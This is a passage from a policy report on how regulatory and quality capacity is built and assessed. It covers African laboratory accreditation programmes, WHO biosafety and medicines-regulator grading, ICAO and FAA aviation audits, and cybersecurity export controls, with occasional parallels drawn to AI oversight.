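The checklist belongs to a related programme, the Stepwise Laboratory Quality Improvement Process Towards Accreditation (SLIPTA). The African Society for Laboratory Medicine (ASLM), a professional body, runs the programme for WHO's African office. The checklist has 12 sections, and the 2015 version has a maximum score of 275 points. A laboratory needs 55% for one star, 65% for two, 75% for three, 85% for four and 95% for five. WHO's guidelines suggest applying for accreditation at four or five stars, although a laboratory with fewer can apply if it has the money and its managers are committed. WHO also grades national medicines regulators in steps.

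Mbagathi Hospital in Nairobi, Kenya, shows how the scoring works. Starting in 2021, mentors from the US-based Association of Public Health Laboratories spent one to two weeks there every two months. They taught on site instead of running SLMTA workshops but used the same checklist. *Establishing a sustainable quality management system in a public clinical laboratory* (Okonji, Maitima and colleagues, 2026) lists the points for each section.

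| Section | Points available | Baseline | Midterm | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and records | 28 | 10 | 25 | 24 |
| Management review | 14 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Organisation and personnel | 22 | 12 | 21 | 22 |
| Client management | 10 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Equipment | 35 | 20 | 25 | 29 |
| Evaluation and audits | 15 | 0 | 9 | 15 |
| Purchasing and inventory | 24 | 17 | 15 | 24 |
| Process control | 32 | 19 | 29 | 32 |
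| Information management | 21 | 9 | 15 | 18 |
| Errors and corrective action | 19 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Incidents and process improvement | 12 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Facilities and biosafety | 43 | 28 | 33 | 41 |
| Published total | 275 | 127 (46%) | 224 (81%) | 260 (94%) |
| Stars | | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The baseline section scores add up to 124, not the published 127, but either total is well short of the 152 points needed for one star. The final score is two points short of five stars. Management review, audits, corrective action and incidents account for about 40% of the gain. The laboratory had five of the 60 points in these four sections at baseline and all 60 at the end. It earned them by checking its own work, recording errors and fixing their causes.

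The laboratory also needed reliable funding. Before the project, the hospital gave it no substantial budget, so it sometimes had to borrow reagents from suppliers or stop testing. The mentors included the hospital's managers in the training, and the managers informally agreed to reinvest what the laboratory earned. The laboratory's revenue doubled in two months, and by 2023 it had a budget of 30 million Kenyan shillings, about $234,000.

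Mbagathi's laboratory earned accreditation in December 2022, 21 months after its baseline audit in March 2021. Okonji and colleagues count 15 months from the start of mentoring. They date the final audit to both 2022 and December 2023, so it is unclear whether its 94% score shows that the laboratory was ready for accreditation or that it kept up its standards for a year afterwards.

### Results across 47 countries

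The largest evaluation, *Evidence from 617 laboratories in 47 countries for SLMTA-driven improvement* (Yao and Luman, 2014), covers laboratories mostly in Africa but also in the Caribbean, Latin America and Southeast Asia. By the end of 2013, 302 of the 617 had finished the programme. Their average score rose from 39% to 64% over an average of 16 months. The share with no stars fell from 85% at baseline to 30% at exit.

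Countries' results varied widely around the average. In Nigeria's first group of 24 laboratories, the median score rose from 63% to 90%. In Malawi's first group of 27, it rose from 38% to 48%, and 19 laboratories still had no stars. Yao and Luman did not test which differences in mentoring, group size or programme length explain this variation.

Only six of the 617 laboratories had earned accreditation by September 2014. They took a median of 31.5 months, but that figure excludes laboratories still working towards accreditation. A research centre in Manhiça, Mozambique, had its first SLIPTA assessment in 2012 and earned accreditation in 2020, as Vubil, Cossa and colleagues recount in *The road map for ISO 15189-laboratory accreditation* (2026).

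The numbers have since grown. By 2020, 154 of the 475 laboratories in SLIPTA had reached at least four stars and 113 (about 24%) were accredited, according to *Examining 7 years of implementing quality management systems in medical laboratories* (Odhiambo, van der Puije and colleagues, 2023). Africa as a whole had 668 accredited laboratories by then, 75% more than in 2013, but most of them had not gone through either programme. South Africa and Kenya, which have their own accreditation bodies, had three quarters of the total. Only 7.7% of lower-tier laboratories were accredited, compared with 30% of higher-tier ones.

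ASLM's *Quality Systems, Standards, Regulation and Accreditation* gives more recent totals of 667 laboratories audited and 187 (28%) accredited after SLIPTA. ASLM had hoped to enrol 2,500 laboratories by 2020. Nzombe, in *Strengthening Laboratory Quality Systems Across Africa*, writes that 674 laboratories had achieved "SLIPTA certification" by 2024. That total is close to the number audited, so "certification" probably means that an auditor had visited and awarded a rating, possibly a low one.

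Costs varied with local prices and with what each study counted. Luman and colleagues found that the workshops cost as little as $1,482 per laboratory in Zimbabwe when taught by local trainers, including audits and supervision. In Cameroon, the workshops cost more than $21,000. Mentoring cost between $5,689 and $24,000. A Kenyan laboratory spent $29,500 on improvements and another $7,000 on accreditation fees. Local trainers were more expensive for the first group in Zimbabwe because they needed training themselves, but over 120 laboratories they would have reduced the total cost from $580,000 to $322,000. No published study had calculated the cost of the whole programme, including the time staff spent on it.

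Tanzania changed the programme after eight years. In 2018 its health ministry found that laboratories struggled to trace the cause of an error, correct it, audit themselves and check that a test method worked on their own equipment. The ministry moved three weeks of intensive training on these four skills to the start of the programme, supplied template documents and cut the total length to nine months. Hospitals now had to apply for a place, which was meant to make their managers more committed.

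By 2023, 50 of Tanzania's 138 assessed laboratories had accreditation, and 47 of the 50 had earned it since the change. Torokaa and colleagues report that 47 of 64 laboratories earned accreditation under the new version, compared with three of 17 under the old one. These figures include only laboratories that had reached three stars, so they mainly reflect the last stage before accreditation. The ministry had also added mentoring for that stage, and hospitals that apply are probably more motivated than average. The pilot did include laboratories that had been stuck at zero or one star, though, so the new version did not start with the easiest cases. The change probably helped, but the comparison can't show how much. Regional referral hospitals did better than district hospitals, with accredited laboratories at 24 of 28 compared with 15 of 81.

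### Weaknesses in the evidence

None of the 28 studies that Luman and colleagues reviewed had a control group. Nearly all of the 617 laboratories provided HIV services, and a laboratory that received new equipment or staff from an HIV project might have improved without SLMTA. Some of the improvement is also due to chance, because a laboratory that does unusually badly in one audit will tend to do better in the next. Laboratories that started below 25% gained 37 points on average, while those that started at 65% or more gained nine, partly because high scorers have less room to improve.

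Selection is another problem. Tanzania's ministry originally chose laboratories with enough qualified staff, suitable buildings and some knowledge of quality management. *Implementing laboratory quality management systems in Ghana* (2026) reports an audit of 49 randomly selected health facilities and public health laboratories between 2021 and 2023. Their median score on a modified version of the checklist was 50%, below the threshold for one star. Ghana had run SLMTA since 2011, mainly in higher-tier laboratories, so progress in laboratories chosen for such programmes is weak evidence about an ordinary district clinic.

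Some auditors were not independent either, and had a reason to want higher scores at the end. *Accelerating the spread of laboratory quality improvement efforts in Botswana* (Mokobela, Moatshe and Modukanele, 2014) reports that the programme's own trainers carried out the audits. *Improving laboratory quality and capacity through leadership and management training* describes a Zambian leadership course whose participants helped to audit the laboratories.

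In the programme's own exit audits, 18 of Nigeria's first 24 laboratories got four or five stars. By April 2019, only nine of the 47 Nigerian laboratories with official SLIPTA audits had that many, according to figures in Datema, Oskam and colleagues' *Review of the Stepwise Laboratory Quality Improvement Process Towards Accreditation (SLIPTA)* (2020). Generous marking in the exit audits is only one possible explanation, because the two groups may contain different laboratories and the checklist had changed in between. Some official audits do show large gains. *From grass to grace* (2014), by Nkwawir, Batumani and colleagues, reports that a hospital laboratory in Bamenda, Cameroon, went from 18% at baseline to 81% in its official audit.

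Even an accurate score mainly measures management. A laboratory can write good procedures, file every record and still misread a blood sample. A certificate for an AI company's management system has a similar limitation. External quality assessment is a better test of accuracy, because an outside organisation sends the laboratory samples whose correct results it already knows. Luman and colleagues found before-and-after results of this kind for only two laboratories, both in Kenya. One went from 60% to 100% correct and the other from 47% to 87%. These gains are large, but two laboratories are too few to establish how closely stars track correct results in the other 615. The organisers could similarly test a team that evaluates AI models by giving it a model in which they had planted a hidden capability.

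It is also unclear how long the gains last. Ninety-two laboratories had another audit a median of 11 months after finishing SLMTA, and 62% of them had improved further, but the other 210 laboratories that had finished had no such audit. Mbagathi had reached two stars between 2011 and 2013. Its progress then stalled, the partner organisation dropped it from mentoring, and by 2021 it was back at zero stars. Few studies follow laboratories after outside support ends, and most cover public or donor-supported ones, as Ebot argues in *The missing middle* (2026). Private laboratories have to pay for quality out of patients' fees, so results from a donor-funded hospital may not apply to them. Private AI developers would also have to pay for improvements that bring in no immediate revenue.

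### Biosafety: from risk groups to risk assessment

The checklist's largest section covers facilities and biosafety, where WHO has moved away from fixed categories. WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* long sorted microbes into four risk groups, based on how dangerous they are to people and communities and whether treatment exists. It also described four biosafety levels for laboratories, from basic to maximum containment. The third edition (2004) warned that an organism's risk group did not by itself determine the biosafety level, but many laboratories and regulators assumed that each group corresponded to one level.

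Under the fourth edition, published in December 2020, staff assess the risks of their own work. They gather information about the organism, the procedure, the equipment and the people involved, then estimate how likely an exposure or release is and how serious it would be. Next, they decide which risks are acceptable, control the rest, and review the assessment when something changes. All laboratories follow core requirements. Riskier work needs heightened control measures, and only the most dangerous work needs maximum containment.

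Because the bacteria that cause scrub typhus and murine typhus are in risk group 3, many rules required a level 3 laboratory for all infectious work with them. *Laboratory-acquired Scrub Typhus and Murine Typhus Infections*, written while WHO was revising its laboratory biosafety manual, uses evidence from past laboratory infections to argue against this blanket rule. Adding a small, dilute sample to a cell culture carries fairly little risk, so staff could do it at level 2 in a biological safety cabinet, an enclosure with filtered airflow. Only the highest-risk work would need level 3. A hospital could then do the early steps without an expensive facility that it might struggle to maintain.

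Cost was a major reason for the change. *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, a 2015 proposal for judging risk in context, says the older fixed standards came from rich countries and that laboratories with few resources could neither meet nor sustain them. It proposes agreeing on an outcome, such as an intact barrier between the pathogen and the outside world, and letting each laboratory choose a workable way to achieve it. This is more practical, but it also gives a poorly funded laboratory room to call inadequate protection "appropriate", even though a virus is just as infectious in a poor country as in a rich one.

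Stricter rules do not always make a laboratory safer. *The Biosafety Research Road Map* (2023), a project by WHO, the World Organisation for Animal Health and the think tank Chatham House, notes that complex equipment can add risk if a laboratory cannot maintain it. Unnecessary procedures can also distract staff or make them feel safer than they are. The project found gaps in the evidence behind many biosafety practices, which make risk harder to assess.

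Judging a procedure takes more expertise than looking up a category, so it is hardest for laboratories with few trained staff. The COVID-19 pandemic put such laboratories under pressure. *Biosafety and biosecurity challenges during the COVID-19 pandemic and beyond* describes how many poorer countries relied on richer ones for information about handling the virus. The article adds that official bodies took up to six months to agree on universal recommendations, so laboratories wrote their own protocols while they still knew little about the virus. This probably overstates how long they were without help, since WHO issued interim biosafety guidance in February 2020. Still, laboratories needed usable default rules before they had enough evidence for a full assessment. AI regulators will often be in the same position when a developer releases a model with a new capability.

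The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's public health agency, tries to build this expertise regionally. It trains and certifies specialists in areas such as managing biological risks, handling waste and maintaining safety cabinets. A small country may own several cabinets but have nobody qualified to test whether they still work. Africa CDC and ASLM also run advanced courses together in managing biological risks.

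ASLM lists three regional centres of excellence, five technical working groups and a legal framework for biosafety and biosecurity that more than ten countries have adopted. It also reports that more than 80 people in 35 countries have been trained to handle dangerous pathogens safely, or about two per country. Like the OPCW's attendance figures, these totals do not show whether laboratories became safer.

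## Aviation and medicines: auditing and grading national regulators

The African programmes score laboratories. Aviation and medicines also have programmes that score national regulators, which oversee the organisations doing the work. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member countries, audits how well governments supervise airlines, airports and air traffic control. WHO grades the authorities that approve medicines and vaccines.

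Aviation needs outside audits because countries depend heavily on each other's regulators. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a country normally accepts the certificates and licences another country has issued to its aircraft and pilots, as long as the issuing country follows ICAO's minimum standards. A passenger boarding a foreign airliner therefore relies on inspectors in the airline's home country, whose work the local authorities rarely see.

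### What ICAO's auditors ask

ICAO launched its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) in 1999. Auditors look for eight "critical elements" that every oversight system needs. The table gives average scores for 159 countries, taken from ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024.

| Critical element | What a country needs | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) |
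|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, premises and records | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| 2. Regulations | Detailed rules that match ICAO's standards | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| 3. State system | An authority with clear duties, enough staff and enough money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| 4. Qualified staff | Minimum qualifications and regular training for inspectors | 48.5 | 63.2 |
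| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment, transport and safety information | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| 6. Licensing and certification | Checks before a pilot, airline or airport may operate | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| 7. Surveillance | Continuing inspections of everyone who holds a licence | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| 8. Resolving safety issues | Timely action on known problems, including penalties | 55.1 | 57.1 |

Auditors assess these elements with "protocol questions". The edition in use from 2022 to 2024 had 790 of them, on eight subjects such as pilot licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation. Auditors mark each answer satisfactory or not satisfactory, and leave out questions that do not apply, such as those about aircraft design in a country that builds no aircraft. A country's score, known as effective implementation, is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. Anyone can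 look up a country's scores by subject in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*.

Every question carries the same weight, so a country loses as much for lacking a procedure to update its regulations as for failing to inspect an airline. ICAO therefore also calculates one score for the last three elements, which concern oversight in practice, and another for priority questions with a significant effect on operational safety. Experts who reviewed the programme for ICAO found that some questions had nothing to do with safety oversight. They also warned that ICAO had set no limit on the number of questions, so the burden on countries and auditors could keep growing.

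The world average score rose from 62% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. Most of the gain came from the first five elements, which rose by an average of 9.6 points, while the last three rose by 3.7. The gap was wider in Western and Central Africa, where the score for legislation reached 83% but the score for resolving safety issues rose only from 29% to 36%. In the region covering North America, Central America and the Caribbean, that score fell from 64% to 57%. In July 2026, ICAO again named the resolution of safety issues, qualified staff and surveillance as the weakest areas worldwide.

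### Findings, corrections and significant safety concerns

Countries first answer the protocol questions themselves on an online platform, as ICAO's *How to Conduct PQ Self-Assessment and Submit/Update Corrective Action Plans (CAPs)* (2024) explains. Each audit finding refers to a single protocol question. After the audit, the country submits a corrective action plan that states what it will do, which office is responsible and the deadline, then uploads evidence as it makes progress.

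ICAO changes an answer to "satisfactory", which raises the country's score, only after its experts have verified that the country has corrected every deficiency in the finding, not just planned to. The experts can check a new law or written procedure from headquarters, but for other findings they have to visit the country and see what inspectors do. Between 2022 and 2024, ICAO carried out 15 of these visits, called validation missions, and 16 remote reviews.

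Full audits are much less frequent than the term "continuous monitoring" suggests. ICAO completed 36 in those three years, and at that pace it would need about 16 years to cover all its members. Nigeria's regulator, for example, was audited in 2016 and again in 2023, when its score rose from 67.1% to 70%, according to BusinessDay (2023). Governments can also request postponements, which delayed ten planned activities. If a government repeatedly delays, ICAO can demand information and, if necessary, treat the matter as a serious safety issue.

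The audits also train the people who take part. ICAO has 114 qualified auditors and specialists on its roster, and 31 countries and the EU's aviation agency have lent it staff for short periods. During the same three years, trainees got 65 places on real audits and other visits. As with nuclear peer reviews, visiting inspectors can use what they learn when they return home, although ICAO has not measured this effect.

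ICAO's most serious finding is a "significant safety concern", which it raises when a country lets an airline or other licence holder operate without meeting minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. ICAO (2025) reports that it identified eleven such concerns from 2022 to 2024, and that countries resolved five. At the end of 2024, nine remained open in six countries: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. A concern is a judgement on the regulator, and ICAO cautions that it does not necessarily mean a particular airline or aircraft is defective.

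### Flight restrictions as a sanction

ICAO cannot ground an airline or fine a government, but other countries enforce its findings by restricting flights. When ICAO's 2015 audit found serious gaps in how Thailand certified airlines, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights. Thailand's regulator then re-examined the airlines that flew abroad, and ICAO lifted its significant safety concern in October 2017.

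The United States has run its own assessments since 1992. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses a country's regulator, not individual airlines, against ICAO's eight critical elements (FAA, *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*). The program covers countries whose airlines fly to the United States, have applied to do so, or have code-share agreements with American airlines, under which one airline sells seats on another's flights (AviTrader, 2023).

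There are two ratings. Category 1 means that a country's oversight meets ICAO's standards. Category 2 means that it has at least one serious deficiency, such as inadequate laws, too few trained inspectors or poor records. FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* sets out the consequences:

- Airlines that already fly to the United States may continue at their current level, under closer FAA surveillance, but may not expand or change their services.
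- Airlines that do not yet fly there may not begin.
- Either group may still offer new flights by hiring an aircraft and crew from an American airline or one from a Category 1 country.

This sanction lets existing passengers keep their flights and gives the airline a strong reason to press its government for better oversight. The FAA also allows time for correction before imposing it. According to Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA assessed Costa Rica in October 2018 and discussed the results with its regulator in February 2019, before announcing the downgrade. Mexico lost its Category 1 rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023, so its airlines could not add American routes for more than two years.

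The European Union publishes a list of airlines that it bans or restricts. If a national regulator cannot meet its international obligations, the EU can ban every airline the regulator has certified. It can also list airlines that have never flown to Europe, to warn travellers who might use them elsewhere. After the June 2026 update, the list included 154 banned airlines, according to FlyMag. The EU had banned 126 of them because of weak national oversight in 16 countries, and six for their own safety deficiencies. The other 22 had certificates from Russia.

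The European Commission argues that the EU Air Safety List prevents accidents because countries under scrutiny tend to improve their oversight to keep their airlines off it. Improvement can take a very long time. All of Kyrgyzstan's airlines were on the first list in 2006, and the EU removed them only in the June 2026 update, citing two decades of progress in oversight (European Commission, *Commission updates EU Air Safety List*, 2026). Shortly before that decision, the Kyrgyz regulator suspended the operating certificates of five airlines, leaving seven (ch-aviation, 2026). ICAO's eighth element calls for this kind of action, which is harder for an official to take than writing a new regulation.

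A ban alone does not supply the missing inspectors, so EU regulations on the list also refer to technical assistance for countries outside the EU. In an article published by the Flight Safety Foundation (2006), IATA, the airlines' trade association, argued that "blacklists alone are not the answer". It offered airlines in poorer regions training, an analysis of their gaps and technical support to pass its own safety audit. IATA was promoting that audit at the time, but its point about help still holds, because a government that lacks qualified staff may be willing to fix a problem but unable to do so.

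### Inspectors shared between small countries

A country with a dozen airliners still needs people who can inspect an engine workshop, an airport and a control tower. Few inspectors can do all three, and the country may not have enough work for a specialist in each. Some governments therefore share staff through a regional safety oversight organisation.

Grenada, Saint Lucia, Antigua and Barbuda, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Saint Kitts and Nevis have delegated oversight tasks to the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority. ICAO sent validation missions to the authority in 2022 and 2023. Other regional bodies, such as the Pacific Aviation Safety Office in Vanuatu, mainly lend inspectors to national authorities, which keep the power to issue certificates.

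Accident investigation is well suited to sharing between countries. It had the lowest world average of the eight audit subjects in 2024, at 56%, because many countries lack the rules, money and staff for it. A small country may go years without a serious accident, so its investigators get little practice. A regional team can maintain its skills by working on cases from several countries. A small country's AI regulator would face a similar problem if it needed a specialist in model testing only once or twice a year.

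ICAO stresses that countries sharing inspectors through a regional body each remain legally responsible for safety and need enough staff of their own to deal with that body and act on what it reports. If a shared inspector finds that an airline's maintenance records are false, a national official may still have to suspend the airline. Sharing also concentrates risk, because a weakness in the regional body can affect all its members at once.

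### Audit scores and accident rates

Countries that comply better with ICAO's standards tend to have fewer aviation deaths. *International standardization compliance in aviation* (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015) found a relationship between compliance and fatalities using negative binomial regression, a statistical method for counts of rare events. A country's economic output and population were also associated with its fatality rate. Spence's earlier master's thesis, *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation* (2013), reported that the fatality rate fell as compliance rose, and that the results were statistically significant regardless of a country's wealth or the size of its airline industry.

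These studies show a correlation. A country with a capable government may have honest courts, well-paid inspectors, good roads to its airports and airlines with newer aircraft as well as a high audit score, and all of these could make flying safer. Controlling for wealth and size removes some of these explanations but not all. A stronger study would follow countries over time and check whether deaths fell more after a country's score improved than in similar countries whose scores stayed the same.

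For a broader comparison, ICAO took the lowest fatal accident rate of any year from 1975 to 1999 and projected how many fatal accidents later traffic would have had at that rate. The actual number was far lower. But aircraft, pilot training and warning systems also improved after 1999, and the comparison cannot separate their effects from those of the audits, which began in the same period. ICAO acknowledges that technology and other safety measures contributed. Unaudited countries do not provide a good comparison group either. ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 members by the end of 2024, and the remaining six included Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen, where war has affected much more than aviation.

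Fatal accidents are also too rare to measure a small regulator's performance. Worldwide, scheduled airlines had 0.27 fatal accidents per million departures in 2024 and 0.11 in 2025. At the 2025 rate, a country with 50,000 departures a year would average one fatal accident about every 180 years, or one every 74 years at the 2024 rate. A single crash can also sharply change the number of deaths. Deaths rose from 296 in 2024 to 387 in 2025, although fatal accidents fell from ten to four, because one crash killed 260 people. An audit score is a more useful guide to what a regulator needs to fix, but the evidence that raising the score saves lives is still indirect.

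### WHO's four maturity levels for medicines regulators

Medicines regulators have a similar problem, since patients cannot tell whether a tablet contains the right dose. WHO has estimated that only about 30% of the world's regulators can properly ensure that medicines and vaccines work and are safe. According to WHO's policy on listed authorities, its member countries asked it in 2014 to assess regulators, help them plan improvements and give them technical support. WHO launched its Global Benchmarking Tool in 2016 to replace several older assessments, according to Devex.

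The tool covers the regulatory system as a whole and eight functions within it:

- approving products for sale;
- monitoring side effects;
- finding substandard and fake products on the market;
- licensing manufacturers, importers and distributors;
- inspecting their premises;
- testing samples in a laboratory;
- overseeing clinical trials;
- checking batches of vaccines before release.

Assessors break these functions into indicators and then into more than 250 requirements, called sub-indicators. For example, a sub-indicator might be that the regulator has enough qualified people to assess reports of side effects. Each sub-indicator belongs to one of four maturity levels, and a regulator has to meet the requirements of the lower levels to reach a higher one.

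| Maturity level | What it means | On WHO's public list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some elements of a regulatory system exist | No |
| 2 | The system is developing and partly performs its essential functions | No |
| 3 | The system is stable, well-functioning and integrated | Yes |
| 4 | The system performs at an advanced level and keeps improving | Yes |

Because ICAO averages its scores, a country with excellent airworthiness inspections can still get a decent overall score if it barely investigates accidents. Under WHO's levels, good laboratory testing cannot make up for having nobody to monitor side effects. The disadvantage of WHO's levels is that a regulator can make years of progress and remain at level 2, while ICAO's percentage would show that progress.

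The country first assesses itself, and WHO's experts then review the evidence and interview staff. Together they write an institutional development plan for closing the gaps they found, which lists the actions, the people responsible, the deadlines and the help required. WHO and other donors can use the plan to direct their support, and a follow-up assessment checks whether the regulator has closed the gaps.

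Nigeria's medicines agency assessed itself, and a WHO assessment in 2019 produced hundreds of recommendations. The agency worked through them with advice from WHO and follow-up reviews, and in March 2022 WHO announced that the agency had reached level 3 for medicines and imported vaccines. This rating did not cover vaccines made in Nigeria, because regulators that oversee vaccine production must perform additional functions, such as checking individual batches.

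Senegal and Rwanda were the seventh and eighth African countries to reach WHO's maturity level 3 for medicines (GMP Publishing, *WHO*), and Ethiopia followed in 2025. Kazakhstan became the first in Central Asia in April 2026. According to WHO (2026), a regulator at this level can formally evaluate products before they enter the country, monitor them afterwards and respond quickly to safety problems, including fake medicines. WHO updated its public *List of National Regulatory Authorities (NRAs) operating at maturity level 3 (ML3)* in August 2026.

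A vaccine manufacturer generally needs a level 3 regulator in its home country before WHO will approve its products for purchase by UN agencies, so a government that wants its vaccine factory to export has a commercial reason to invest in its regulator. Countries that only import medicines have a weaker incentive, even though their patients need oversight just as much. WHO does not ban medicines from countries at level 1 or 2, and the public list does not name their regulators.

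### Reliance on another regulator's assessment

Even a level 3 regulator does not have to examine everything itself. It can practise reliance, which means using another regulator's assessment to reach its own decision. WHO created the status of WHO-Listed Authority to help countries decide whose assessments to use. To be listed, a regulator must first reach level 3 and then pass a further evaluation of how it performs in practice. Each listing applies to a particular scope (WHO, 2025), so an authority could qualify for vaccines without qualifying for all medicines.

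In August 2025, WHO added the regulators of Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, bringing the total to 39 agencies (PAHO, 2025). Most of the 39 belong to the EU's shared regulatory network, so the total is a poor measure of how widely such expertise has spread. While it evaluates more regulators, WHO also keeps a transitional list for medicines and vaccines, which has 56 national regulators plus the EU. Some of them qualified under an older system that classed regulators as "stringent" largely because they belonged to an international group of mostly wealthy countries. In July 2026, WHO published its first transitional list for medical devices, with 12 regulators (Eglovitch, 2026).

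Suppose a small African regulator with ten assessors receives an application for a new HIV tablet. Reviewing the trial data, the manufacturing process and the factory could take its staff many months. WHO has already assessed the tablet and inspected the factory, and the manufacturer agrees to let WHO share its full reports. Under WHO's collaborative procedure for such products, the regulator aims to decide within 90 days of receiving the reports. It avoids paying for a foreign inspection and repeating the technical review, so its assessors can spend more time on products that nobody else has examined.

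The regulator must still judge several things itself. It must confirm that the tablet has the same ingredients, factory and packaging as the one WHO assessed. It must also check that the tablet stays stable in the local climate, since data from storage at 25°C do not show how it will keep in a warehouse at 30°C and high humidity. It needs to consider patients' other diseases and medicines, approve a label that local health workers can understand, and monitor side effects once people start taking the tablet. WHO (2026) accordingly states in its device list that "ultimate responsibility" for using the list rests with those who rely on it.

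A regulator that relies on foreign reviews therefore needs less expertise, but it still needs staff who can read a foreign report well enough to notice what the report leaves out. A regulator that copies every foreign approval saves money at first, but its staff may never learn to assess a locally made product that no foreign authority has reason to review.

### Paper compliance, commercial advantage and shared errors

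Critics can use ICAO's own figures to argue that countries build capacity to score well on the audit. Scores on the first five elements, which officials can raise largely by passing laws, writing manuals and setting training requirements, improved far more than scores on the last three. The laboratory star ratings have the same weakness.

Repeat audits also cast doubt on whether the gains last. Between 2014 and 2024, 50 repeat audits produced a higher score and 39 a lower one. The gains averaged 20.8 points and the losses 15.3, for an overall average gain of 4.9. ICAO takes this to mean that countries tend to improve with each audit. But from 2022 to 2024, there were 25 gains averaging 11.2 points and 17 losses averaging 17.0, so the average change was roughly zero. ICAO chooses countries for audit partly according to risk, so these countries may not be typical, but regulators can clearly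 get worse between audits.

The best defence of assessing written rules is that they usually have to come first. An inspector cannot ground an aircraft without a law that allows it, and a country starting from nothing will improve on paper before it improves in practice. ICAO has tried to make its audits harder to pass on documents alone. Its 2024 edition of the protocol questions, which it planned to use for audits from July 2025, includes questions about how well a country's national safety programme performs. WHO requires a performance evaluation beyond level 3 for its listed authorities. These changes reduce the problem, but neither organisation can watch a regulator's everyday work for years at a time.

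A wealthy country's rating can also benefit its own companies. While Mexico was in Category 2, American airlines could add flights between the two countries and Mexican airlines could not. This does not prove that commerce motivated the rating. The FAA applies ICAO's standards, and the downgrade also hurt Delta, an American company that owned part of Aeromexico and could no longer sell seats on Aeromexico's flights under its own code. Outsiders can compare a rating with ICAO's published scores, and a large unexplained difference would be grounds for suspicion. ICAO's separate finding of a significant safety concern about Russia supports the EU's ban on Russian-certified airlines.

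When regulators rely on each other's assessments, one regulator's error can spread to other countries, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA certified the aircraft in 2017 after leaving much of the detailed work to Boeing. It failed to recognise the danger of a system that could repeatedly push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Regulators elsewhere largely accepted the FAA's assessment. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people.

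Requiring every country to repeat the whole certification would have been impractical. Most lack the engineers, and the rest would have spent years duplicating tests that were sound. But the regulators had kept the power to reach their own decisions, and they used it after the second crash. China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did, and the EU one day before. European regulators then did their own review, including test flights, before allowing the aircraft back into service in January 2021. Authorities that reuse each other's AI test results will need the same freedom to disagree, and enough technical staff to choose which parts of a foreign assessment to recheck.

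## Cybersecurity: building capacity without a control list

Of the older fields, cybersecurity has the most in common with AI. Private companies write most of the software, they change it constantly, and attackers and defenders need the same skills. The field's best-known catalogue of software flaws, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), added about 40,000 in 2024 and helps owners identify what to repair. Some laws require companies or public agencies to report or fix certain flaws, but a CVE entry does not itself restrict who may study a flaw or share information about it. When governments tried to write a control list for hacking tools, they caused trouble for the people who fix flaws.

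### The attempt to list intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods need an export licence. In December 2013 its 41 members added controls related to "intrusion software", largely because European companies had sold spying tools to repressive governments. The members defined intrusion software as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and then extracts data or runs instructions from outside. The controls covered systems for creating, delivering or controlling intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

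This wording also described ordinary defensive work. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a short program to prove that an attacker could exploit it, then sends the program to the software's maker. If the maker was abroad, sending it could count as exporting controlled technology. Published information was exempt, so the researcher might have needed a licence to report the flaw privately, but could post the program where anyone, including criminals, could get it. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, reportedly because of the cost of complying with the controls.

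The US Department of Commerce proposed its version of the rule in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments, many warning that it would damage security research. It shelved the proposal and asked the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response from the technology controls. The US rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original listing.

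The listing still had some use. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan company that sold spyware to governments. Licensing can work for a finished product with a known seller and customer, but it works badly for knowledge that defenders in different countries may have to share within hours.

### What programmes teach instead

Most cybersecurity programmes teach procedures that people can follow whatever the software, usually starting with incident response. Staff learn to recognise an attack, judge how serious it is, isolate the affected machines, preserve evidence, restore service and record what went wrong. *Introduction to Computer Security Incident Response Teams (CSIRTs)* (2023), a guidebook for new employees published by DCAF, a Geneva-based centre on security governance, also covers ethics, legal issues and cooperation with the police. Responders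 see other organisations' secrets, so they need discretion as well as technical skill.

Risk assessment helps an organisation decide what to protect first. A hospital can list its systems, estimate how likely an attack on each is to succeed and how badly it would harm patients, and spend its budget on the systems where the combined risk is highest. WHO now asks laboratories to assess the risks from microbes in much the same way.

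Vulnerability disclosure follows a routine in which the finder reports a flaw privately, the maker confirms it and prepares a fix, and the two agree on a publication date. A coordinator may step in if the maker doesn't answer or if several companies use the same faulty component. The membership guide of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international body, describes taking in reports, analysing them, coordinating and disclosing as separate services that a team can offer (FIRST, 2023).

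Companies that practise secure development try to prevent flaws before they release software. They restrict who can change the code, check components from suppliers, test for common errors and deliver fixes quickly. Governments have published guidelines that apply these practices to AI. Unlike training for local officials, improving a company's development process protects all its customers, including those in countries without a capable regulator.

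### How a country builds a response team

Many countries have a national computer security incident response team, or CSIRT. *Global CSIRT Maturity Framework* (Duijnhoven, van Schie and Stikvoort, 2021) traces the idea to a worm that spread across the internet in November 1988, after which universities set up most of the first teams.

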